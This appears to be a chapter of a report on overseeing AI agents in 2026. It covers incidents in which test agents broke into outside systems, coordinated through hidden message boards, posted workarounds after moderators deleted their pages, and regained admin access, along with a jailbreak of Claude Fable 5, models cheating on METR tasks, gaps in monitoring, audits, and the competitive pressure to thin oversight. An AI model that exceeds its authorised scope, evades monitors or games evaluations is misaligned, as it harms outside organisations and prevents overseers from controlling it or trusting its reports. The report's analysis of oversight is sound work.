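OpenAI's agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI's alert came about 188 hours later, at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 that day. Detection therefore took up about 97% of the time between the first command and the start of the shutdown. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more generally that developers' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with their models.

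Agents still did serious damage in the remaining five and a half hours. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took control of some of the company's cloud systems.

Alerts had given OpenAI a chance to act before the breach. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were exchanging messages through an internal system, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

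US congressman Greg Casar objected in a letter to OpenAI that it had let evaluations continue after both alerts. That is a fair description of June, but in July OpenAI briefly stopped the work and tried to fix the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know at the time about the agents' message board or why it mattered.

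A pause of a day or two in June would have done little harm, because this was an internal test with no customers waiting for it. The staff also already knew that agents were using a system in a way nobody had intended. The decision to continue may have looked better to someone on call than it does in hindsight, since most security alerts turn out to be harmless. Under OpenAI's new rule, the staff would have had to show that the alert was false before letting the run continue.

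OpenAI also says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The earlier warning might have helped if the responders had not made the same decision as in June.

#### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before anyone in Australia knew about the problem. The agent had been researching public spending on medicine when it gained access to non-public files in the statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

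- **54 days** passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, during a review of billions of past agent runs.
- **29 more days** passed before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- **About 36 hours** passed before the agency's staff saw the email, which OpenAI had sent to an inbox for security tips from the public.
- **Four more days** passed while the staff confirmed the vulnerability and decided to take the portal offline.

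OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Unverified warnings can waste other people's time. The consequences here were also small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

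However, OpenAI didn't know how small the risk to others was. The agent had found a weakness in a public website, and somebody else could have found it during the 29 days. A short provisional warning to a named security officer in August, with the full investigation to follow, would have let the agency take the portal offline about a month earlier.

#### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic acted faster once it began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and sent notices to the three affected organisations four days later. But the incidents went back as far as April, and Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations had noticed the intrusions. When Anthropic made the incidents public, it was still trying to reach one of the organisations.

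In one of the three cases, the model stopped by itself after it concluded that the system it had broken into wasn't part of the exercise. By then it had scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. This kind of self-restraint limits the damage, but here it came too late to prevent the breach. The other two models didn't stop when they had reason to believe the systems were real.

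A developer can also stop its agents without telling anyone. Fortune (2026) describes agents that left messages for one another on a German wiki. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity ended abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site. Outside researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents and shut them down, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If so, OpenAI contained the problem without explaining to the moderators what had happened to their site.

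### Undoing the damage

Stopping an agent does not undo the changes it has made. OpenAI's responders spent the first hours of 20 July deleting 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabling 311 storage areas they had used to exchange messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding the affected computer cluster, its database and its storage from scratch.

Rebuilding takes much longer than deleting accounts, but responders who removed only the accounts they knew about could have missed access material that the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found such material from earlier agents and used it to regain administrator control. Responders also needed to keep copies of what they removed, because a rebuilt system no longer contains the evidence of how the agents got in.

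Copied data is worse, since nobody can undo a disclosure. The agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and had already replaced two when OpenAI called, but it couldn't make the copied code private again. Meta could likewise withdraw its employees' access to the exposed data, but it couldn't make them forget what they had read.

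Restoring a backup can destroy good work along with bad. Suppose the payroll firm's agent wrongly alters the tax records at ten in the morning and somebody notices at three. Restoring the previous night's backup removes the agent's errors but also everything the staff entered that day. If the firm's log holds the old value of every field the agent changed, the firm can restore only those fields. This is enough only if no other process has used the wrong values. Once the payslips have gone out, the firm also has to issue corrections and may have to recover money from its clients' employees.

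A firm can avoid some of these problems by delaying the effect of an action. If payments wait two hours before they leave the bank, a wrong one does no harm as long as the firm can detect it, decide what to do and cancel it in that time. Deleted files can likewise stay in a recovery folder for a month. In terms of the delay formula, the agent may take as many actions as before, but none becomes final until people have had time to respond. This doesn't help with actions whose value depends on speed, or with an agent that can empty the recovery folder.

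Finding out what needs undoing is expensive too. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, and that it has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and cut off every user three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a few partners for defensive work.

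The order covered only foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

Customers had no warning and no date for the model's return. Vercel, which gives software developers access to many companies' models, said in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it didn't know if or when access would resume. Anthropic's other models still worked, so a firm could switch to one if its product allowed. Few firms can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, but the same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would have done far more damage.

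The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Some US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and these then go to an older model, so customers still faced some disruption after the suspension ended.

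The suspension probably did not prevent much harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If these findings are right, anyone who wanted this help could have got it from other models during the 19-day suspension. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* also reports the company's objection that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad way around the safeguards.

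Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government had to act before the tests existed. It could reasonably have worried that a technique that unlocked one borderline ability would unlock worse ones. It also had reason to act early, because a suspension can be reversed and the damage from a cyberattack often can't. But the same reasoning would justify suspending almost any capable model, since researchers nearly always find a way past the safeguards.

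Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to separate serious cases from minor ones. The draft scores a technique by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can obtain it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion. A score would have been useful on 12 June only if somebody could have produced it within hours, but Anthropic's review with the government took about two weeks.

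### A cancelled release and several pauses

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had access to it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and was still holding it back in mid-November.

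The cancellation disrupted customers much less than the Fable 5 suspension did, because they lost an expected upgrade but nothing they were already using. OpenAI bore most of the cost, having trained a model it couldn't sell. However, cancelling a release doesn't by itself prevent a developer from using the model internally, and all four incidents above began during internal work.

Training pauses can reach that internal work. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 differed in what they covered and how they ended:

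- **July.** On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, as well as models derived from it. It never intended to sell that model, so customers lost nothing. OpenAI allows models to restart only one workload at a time, under tighter restrictions.
- **August.** OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. According to its *Path to Astra*, this lasted two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Customers began to get GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the pause probably delayed them by a few weeks at most.
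- **September.** After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Press Trust of India connected this pause with the 20 September incident, whereas the Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

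OpenAI said it would resume training after the September pause once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Some of the work evidently resumed, because AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra on long tasks that required tools. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Anthropic, after its own three breaches, also temporarily halted some of its training and strengthened its security.

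A pause that ends on a fixed date is easy for outsiders to check, but the company may restart before it has solved the problem. OpenAI's September condition ties the restart to the safeguards instead. This is better in principle, but OpenAI itself decides when it is confident enough to restart.

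## Internal and outside audits

A company that restarts training because it trusts its new safeguards is judging its own work. An audit lets somebody else check, usually in six steps:

1. **Choose a claim.** A developer might claim, for example, that it monitors nearly everything its agents do.
2. **Arrange access.** The developer provides what the auditor needs to examine the claim, such as source code, logs and interviews with engineers.
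3. **Test.** The auditor compares the monitor's records with other records of the same activity and looks for anything the monitor missed.
4. **Report to the developer.** The developer can correct factual errors and learns what it has to repair.
5. **Publish.** The contract determines what the developer may remove first.
6. **Check the repairs.** The auditor repeats the tests that exposed the faults.

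Choosing which claim to audit can be the hardest part. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. No settled method exists, either, for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A claim about monitoring coverage is much easier to audit, because the auditor can count what the monitor received.

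### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring to find out how much agent activity it covered and whether agents could get around it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI gave both access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

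According to CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, the researchers put the share of traffic eligible for monitoring at 75% to 94% for internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or anything as powerful. Even a perfect monitor would have missed the other 6% to 25%. Unless harm was much rarer in that traffic than in the rest, monitoring alone could not have reached the 99.6% detection rate in the earlier worked example.

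This estimate seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its traffic, but both could be right. OpenAI may have counted only the traffic its system was supposed to cover, or measured coverage later. METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. An auditor therefore has to establish what traffic a coverage figure is a percentage of and what date it applies to.

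The researchers also found that agents could in principle have escaped monitoring for hundreds of actions or acted with the full permissions of the employee running them. They were testing what agents could do, so these findings do not show that any agent had done either.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. A repeat test is most informative when it includes new attacks, because a developer can't pass it just by fixing the known examples. Apollo's second test of Claude Code's auto mode included new attacks.

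### Auditors inside and outside the company

Many large companies have *internal auditors*, employees who check whether other departments follow the company's rules. Ideally, they report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. At an AI developer, internal auditors could check whether staff ran the required tests before a release, or whether alerts from safety monitors reach someone. The team that built the monitors can't do this job well, because it would be checking its own work.

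Internal auditors can see trade secrets and repeat their checks every month. They are less able to reassure outsiders, because the company pays them and decides whether anyone else reads their reports. They may also share their colleagues' assumptions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason for using outside assessors.

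Anthropic's first search of its old test transcripts had a blind spot, which staff discovered only while compiling records for METR. This is a single case, but it suggests that preparing for an outside auditor can be useful even before the auditor starts work.

Outside auditors don't have time to check everything, but they can repeat a sample of the internal auditors' checks. If the results agree, they have more reason to trust the checks they didn't repeat.

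### From one model to a whole company

Outside evaluators have often tested a single model shortly before its release. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. OpenAI provided both the finished model and a version without safeguards, along with the raw chains of thought and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR (2026) says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

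METR also had trouble measuring Sol's abilities because the model cheated on many tasks. It estimated Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and considered neither figure reliable. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated openly, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught similar behaviour inside the company. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says that evaluations before release can't determine whether a model has learned this, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

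Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give other reasons to examine the whole company. An auditor may test a well-controlled flagship product while the company runs a riskier model internally. The company may change a model's tools or filters after the audit. Parts that are safe separately can become unsafe when combined. A company with a secure product may still protect its model weights poorly.

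The Hugging Face break-in shows how an accurate audit could still mislead. The break-in began in an internal evaluation that ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's commercial products. An auditor who examined only those products could have truthfully given them a good report in June.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. For instance, records of computing use can reveal a large, undisclosed training run.

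METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a similar change, from assessing one model at a time to assessing each company periodically. The first result was the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which information could become public, and then wrote a report on all four.

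The subject was *rogue deployments*, groups of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. METR considered whether the companies' internal agents had the means to start one, a possible motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to start one that would be very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

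The pilot's biggest weakness was that a company could withdraw, without METR disclosing it, any time before approving the use of its non-public information. If one company in five has a serious problem, and half of those companies withdraw while all the others stay, only one in nine of the remaining companies has a serious problem, and the industry looks almost twice as safe as it is.

METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It says it avoided prominent comparisons between companies as well. These may have been reasonable concessions to get four competitors to take part, but a payroll firm choosing a supplier would want those comparisons.

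### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how much an auditor could have found. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this:

| Level | Evidence the auditor gets | What the auditor does | What can still go unnoticed | Rough cost | Feasible from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, its chains of thought, some internal documents, the company's statements | Tests for dangerous abilities and interviews key staff, over weeks or a few months | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
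| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents | Repeats some company tests, checks that customers get the model it tested, and interviews staff across departments, over months | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, plus internal communications about safety | Follows major decisions as they happen, for years, and can examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
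| AAL-4, very high | Everything above, with tamper-evident logs and access to hardware | Verifies hardware and makes unannounced inspections, using several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs and dates are the paper's own rough estimates from January 2026. Some of its co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

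An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on what the company says, whereas an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, but that evidence comes from samples. Suppose four of a company's 200 workloads run without monitoring and the auditor examines 20 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the four is only about 35%, and it could be zero if the company chooses the 20.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They leave open when the higher levels should apply. Developers' own capability thresholds could determine this. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High might require an AAL-2 audit and one rated Critical an AAL-3 audit. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, so an auditor who arrives just before release would be too late.

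Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to wait for an audit that didn't exist or accept a weaker one, because GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in September 2026, several months before the paper expects AAL-3 to become feasible. If required assurance is to rise with capability, auditors and companies have to develop the methods for the next level before a model reaches the capability that requires it.

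Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion stops being valid. They propose occasional deep reviews of how a company makes decisions, a new review after every major release or incident, and automated checks on settings that change daily.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

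An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in such evaluators. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access".

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

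Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is developing an intermediate level of access for evaluators who could publish without approval but would see less than METR does.

METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did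 between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

This conclusion is difficult for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But the report says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would help most.

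*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders would need the redacted material to test that judgement.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people are too few to audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of them. He would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

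His objection is strongest for an audit of the whole company. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on a single question. That may be enough to answer it fairly well, but at that rate six people could cover only about ten questions a year.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the terms at length.

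| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale and publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
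| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal activations of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

Apollo's task comes closest to a classic audit, because OpenAI has stated four claims for it to examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would be detectable if they did. Apollo could disprove any of these claims with a counterexample, but confirming them is harder, partly because in Apollo's earlier work Astra often suspected that it was being tested.

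As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An auditor with that task could ask, for example, why staff let the cyber evaluations continue after the alert in June and whether the new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity works in practice.

Many researchers think the access OpenAI gives outside assessors falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, one of the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can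 have a substantive conversation.

Three safety employees whom OpenAI recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from the promise. They know the earlier arrangements well, though they also have a dispute with the company. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors.

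OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right about the promise, since an ordinary employee can message a colleague without asking for permission. How much the restrictions matter depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Apollo can use training data and saved versions of the model to learn what training rewarded. Six people working full-time for four months would also put in more than three times METR's effort at Anthropic. But an auditor who wants to know why a manager overruled a safety concern needs private interviews and internal messages.

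### Payment and dependence on the company

METR accepts no funding from AI companies. It relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. However, Anthropic gave METR free use of models for the October assessment.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic considers pooled or government funding a better system. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client. But it also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it benefits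 when customers trust the models it evaluates.

An evaluator can also depend on a company that doesn't pay it. METR can't assess a developer that refuses access, and it acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced its Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so they can favour less demanding ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to discourage this, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. At AAL-3 and above, they would require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit.

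### Redactions and restrictions on tools

The right to publish has varied a good deal in 2026:

| Exercise | Could the company block the findings? | Could the evaluators disclose redactions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | No, but it could withdraw silently before approving its information | METR mentioned only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
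| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Yes, if they depended on non-public information | METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | No |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | No | Yes, and METR could say whether its findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Not for being unfavourable, but Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say | Yes, including how they affect its conclusions |

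Apollo's terms for employee interviews could give OpenAI a lot of control over what Apollo publishes. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues skipped a test, Apollo can't publish that account unless OpenAI confirms it or a record shows it. Apollo can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

A developer can also limit which tools an evaluator uses. AISI is a government body and doesn't need OpenAI's money, but it still had to accept OpenAI's temporary request to process Astra's full reasoning text only with OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have let AISI run an openly released model on a sealed computer, which would have protected the text and still allowed an independent check.

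Evaluators sometimes need to keep test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method that keeps test prompts hidden from the company. Three Google DeepMind researchers confirm that Google can't see the prompts, and expect this to be most valuable in cybersecurity and government tests.

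### The case for trade secrets

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. METR works with several competing developers, so the concern is reasonable even if its staff are careful. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is also a safety argument, because faster progress elsewhere would leave less time to improve oversight.

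Evaluators can be hacked too. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers had also tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

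Information can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. If a training method makes models improve twice as fast, rivals would like to copy it and the public has reason to know about it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and a redacted version to the public. Auditors could examine the most sensitive records on the company's premises, as advisers do before a merger.

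They also recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would give companies a reason to withhold less. At present, a reader can't tell whether a redaction hides embarrassing evidence or a genuine secret. An independent mediator who had seen the evidence could decide, but at Anthropic, METR can only object publicly and describe in general terms what is missing.

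## What oversight costs and how competition weakens it

Oversight takes a company money and time, so a competitor that does less of it may be able to sell its agents sooner and more cheaply. Engineering can reduce some of these costs, but most of them grow as customers use agents more.

| Cost | What lowers it | What raises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing for monitors | Cheaper first checks | Every additional action an agent takes |
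| Delay while a check runs | Faster monitors, exemptions for safe actions | Longer tasks with more steps |
| Harmless work that a monitor blocks | A lower false positive rate | More actions at the same rate |
| Reviewers' time | Fewer and better-ranked alarms | More alarms, harder work to judge |
| Postponed releases and training | Safeguards that are ready early | Rivals close behind |

Engineering has reduced the computing costs of oversight more than its other costs. Anthropic, for example, has made its constitutional classifiers cheaper to run. But if a company makes each check ten times cheaper and its agents then take ten times as many actions, it pays as much as before. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on several subscription plans for the extra text that the auto-mode classifier processes. Those customers no longer have a financial reason to switch the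 classifier off, but Anthropic now bears a cost that grows with their use.

Reviewers are harder to make cheaper, because each alarm still takes up a person's time.

The cost of postponing a release depends mostly on how close the competition is. In February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that chief executive Dario Amodei told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and it came out slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful.

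A developer loses more when it delays a release for longer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### A two-company example

Suppose two developers sell similar agents. Each can keep full oversight or thin it by checking fewer actions, hiring fewer reviewers or releasing models before their safeguards are ready. Thin oversight leads to accidents, and h is the loss a company expects from its own accidents. The table gives each company's earnings in arbitrary units.

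| | B keeps full oversight | B thins its oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps full oversight** | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 4, B: 14 − h |
| **A thins its oversight** | A: 14 − h, B: 4 | A: 10 − h, B: 10 − h |

Thinning oversight saves a company 2, so both companies earn 10 − h if both do it. A company that thins alone also takes 4 from its rival by selling sooner or more cheaply. If the rival has already thinned, a company that thins too wins back the 4 it was losing. Either way, a company that thins gains 6 and loses h.

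If h is 3, each company does better with thin oversight whatever the other does. Each ends up with 7, although both would have had 8 with full oversight. If h is above 6, each prefers full oversight even when its rival chooses thin oversight.

A company with no rival would thin its oversight only if h were below 2, the amount it saves by doing so. Competition raises that limit to 6. Between 2 and 6, both companies would earn more if an agreement or a law held them to full oversight, so they have a reason to want one. Below 2, both earn more with thin oversight, so neither has a financial reason to support a rule against it.

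#### Harm to outsiders

A company's own loss, h, includes repairs, lost customers and any compensation it has to pay, but not the harm that other people bear. Suppose thin oversight causes expected harm of 10 per company, and the company bears 3 of that. Both companies still thin their oversight, because 3 is below 6. They earn 14 between them, while outsiders lose 14. If both kept full oversight and it prevented every accident, they would earn 16 between them and outsiders would lose nothing.

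If a company bears 30% of the harm it causes, the total harm has to exceed 20 before the company chooses full oversight voluntarily. Outsiders can bear part of the harm, as the incidents of summer 2026 show. OpenAI's agents copied Hugging Face's private code and got into an Australian government portal, and neither incident gave OpenAI's customers much direct reason to leave. Liability can make a company bear more of the harm, which raises h.

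#### What the model leaves out

The numbers are invented, and real companies choose among many levels of oversight and compete repeatedly. At h = 3, a company that thins its oversight first earns 11 instead of 8 in that round, a gain of 3. If its rival then thins too, both earn 7 in every later round, 1 less than before, and the first company ends up worse off if there are more than three such rounds. Repeated competition can therefore sustain full oversight, but only if each company can see what the other is doing and neither expects the competition to end soon. A developer that believes its next model will give it a decisive lead has less reason to care about later rounds.

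Audits could provide that visibility. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that voluntary standards will work better if embedded evaluators can verify them.

An accident at one company can also hurt its rivals. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several industry-wide bills proposed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a rival's accidents harm a company equally whether or not it is careful itself, the company's best choice stays the same, but an arrangement that keeps both companies careful becomes more valuable.

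Greater capability has an uncertain effect on oversight. More capable agents can do more damage, which raises h and favours oversight. But being first with a better agent may win more customers, so the gain from thinning oversight could rise just as fast. The model leaves out what customers gain from competition, such as lower prices and better products.

### The pause pledge

A company can try to avoid this problem by promising to be careful whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's safety policy once came close to such a promise. According to Infobae, the 2025 version required Anthropic to take a temporary measure, such as weakening a model or postponing its release, if the model reached the threshold for biological weapons and the company couldn't immediately put the required safeguards in place.

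When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is roughly how one would expect a company in the two-company example to behave, because the smaller a developer's lead, the more customers it may lose by waiting.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei explains more fully why he opposes a pause. He argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The concern about authoritarian states differs from a concern about profit, because a pause may make the world less safe if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place.

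Anthropic also has a commercial reason. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

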